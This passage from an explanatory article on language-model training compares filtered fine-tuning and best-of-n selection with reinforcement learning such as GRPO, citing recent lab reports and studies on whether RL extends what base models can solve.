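But fresh samples aren't always enough to match reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. Their version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning repeatedly drew answers from the latest model. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 30.2% to 36.7%, while GRPO and PPO both raised it to 46.4%. GRPO also beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 7 to 12 points with two other models. The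 researchers attribute GRPO's advantage to learning from wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't separate this from GRPO's other features.

Filtered fine-tuning can even make a model worse. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes a model that ranks items. Its developers sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts and trained the model on the first one that passed a checker, if any did. The test score of the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 0.237 to 0.211.

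These results suggest that selection performs nearly as well as reinforcement learning when developers resample often and have a large set of problems, but the benefit of learning from failures varies a lot between tasks.

### Where laboratories use selection now

Recent technical reports mostly describe using the two methods together, with the selected responses serving as fine-tuning data before or between stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, is an influential example. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs its development as four stages, one of which was rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others meant to improve skills such as writing and role-play.

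*GLM-5* (2026) similarly constructed logic problems with checkable answers and used rejection sampling to make fine-tuning data from them. It then applied reinforcement learning for reasoning, for tasks that require tools, and for general behavior.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, describes using selection between two stages of reinforcement learning. The developers drew four responses per question from the model trained in the first stage and kept those that passed several filters, including the automatic answer check that had served as the reward. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the selected responses, much as was done for Llama 2, and used it to start the second stage.

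Selection also transfers skills from a stronger model to a weaker one. For *Marathoner* (2026), developers had the large model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 computer tasks with each of three agent programs. They used the task reward to select the 40,820 successful attempts and trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on them. About 26% of attempts succeeded, assuming Kimi K3 made one attempt per task with each program.

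*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports a direct test of how much the filter itself contributes, using the model GLM-4.6, which had an average benchmark score of 0.405. Training the model on 1,181 unfiltered records of its own work cut the score to 0.205, while training it on the same number of filtered records raised the score to 0.421. In this case the filter mainly prevented damage, and the gain over the original model was small.

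For one phase of fine-tuning, *K2-Horizon* (2026) used every record from its teacher models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, without filtering out failed attempts. Perhaps this was acceptable because failed attempts by a much stronger model may still contain many useful steps.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training process that relies less on selecting whole responses. DeepSeek trained specialist models with fine-tuning and GRPO, then combined more than ten of them through on-policy distillation. The final model, the student, writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities give it far more information per response than a single score does. The training minimizes KL(student ‖ specialist), the same direction of KL divergence that variational best-of-n uses.

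DeepSeek also stopped using reward models that output a single number. It uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy itself judges responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. Across these reports, checkers and tests now do much of what learned reward models did in Llama 2.

Coding systems choose among parallel attempts in a similar way at answering time. A system from Stanford Scaling Intelligence, a research group, writes ten candidate edits, each with its own test, for every issue in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. A language model then selects one of the three edits that pass the most tests. Trae, ByteDance's AI coding tool, uses three different models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) to write varied candidates. It filters them with the project's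 existing tests, and then a selector agent chooses one. Tests catch errors that a language model might overlook, but several candidates may pass them all, so both systems still need a model to make the final choice.

### Can reinforcement learning escape the base policy's limits?

Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because its gains compound. If each update doubles the odds of a response, ten updates raise its probability from 0.1% to about 51%. But the policy must generate a response before that response can be rewarded. A response that never appears during training can become more likely only through what the model learns from other responses and prompts.

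The factual-recall experiments show how much compounding can improve a model. Yang, Zang and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from each original model and looked at questions that its default answer got wrong. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly answered about 84% of the questions where at least 65 of the 128 samples had been right, and about 52% of those where 9 to 16 had been right. It also correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions where no sample had been right.

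These rare answers were also the most useful for training. Questions with no right answer among 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. The model may still be able to answer such a question, since a right answer with a probability of 0.5% is missing from 128 samples 53% of the time. During training, the model gets more chances to produce that answer, and each success makes the next more likely.

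Reinforcement learning found these answers, which one round of selection from a fixed batch would have missed. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning produces anything the original model couldn't, because the original models could usually find the facts it had made accessible when given 256 attempts per question.

Math experiments show a similar result. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than the original models when both get a few attempts, but fewer when both get tens or hundreds. In Chaudhry's experiment, the starting model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems within 64 attempts and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference too small to be meaningful on so few problems. GRPO made the model's solutions more reliable but didn't extend the set of problems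 it could solve.

In these comparisons, a model can get credit for reaching the right answer by luck. If it guesses correctly 2% of the time, it has a 99% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if the reasoning is also correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts.

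Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided some of this uncertainty by controlling which methods a model knew. They used arithmetic puzzles in which symbols replace numbers. Some puzzles ask for the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others give the result and ask for the starting value, which is easiest to find by working backward. The researchers taught a small model one method or both, then applied GRPO to harder puzzles.

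All three versions began with about 80% accuracy on the easier puzzles. On the harder ones, accuracy leveled off at about 60% for the version that had only the forward method and about 50% for the one that had only the backward method. The version that had both exceeded 95% because it learned which method suited which puzzle. It also got better at executing the methods. None of the versions developed a new method, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, so larger runs could give different results.

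*Gumbel Substitution* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves. During training, the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved within two attempts rose from 19.0% to 49.0%. On another benchmark, TMax, the share solved within four attempts rose from 36.5% to 80.5%. But two to four attempts are too few to establish whether the range widened, since earlier studies also found trained models ahead of their base models with so few attempts.

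For most users, what a model solves in one attempt matters more than what it could solve in hundreds. Extra attempts help only if a scorer can recognize the right answer, and the learned verifier in the earlier Gemma 2B experiment often failed to do so. Reinforcement learning is therefore valuable when it makes a rare correct answer the usual one, even if the original model could already write that answer.
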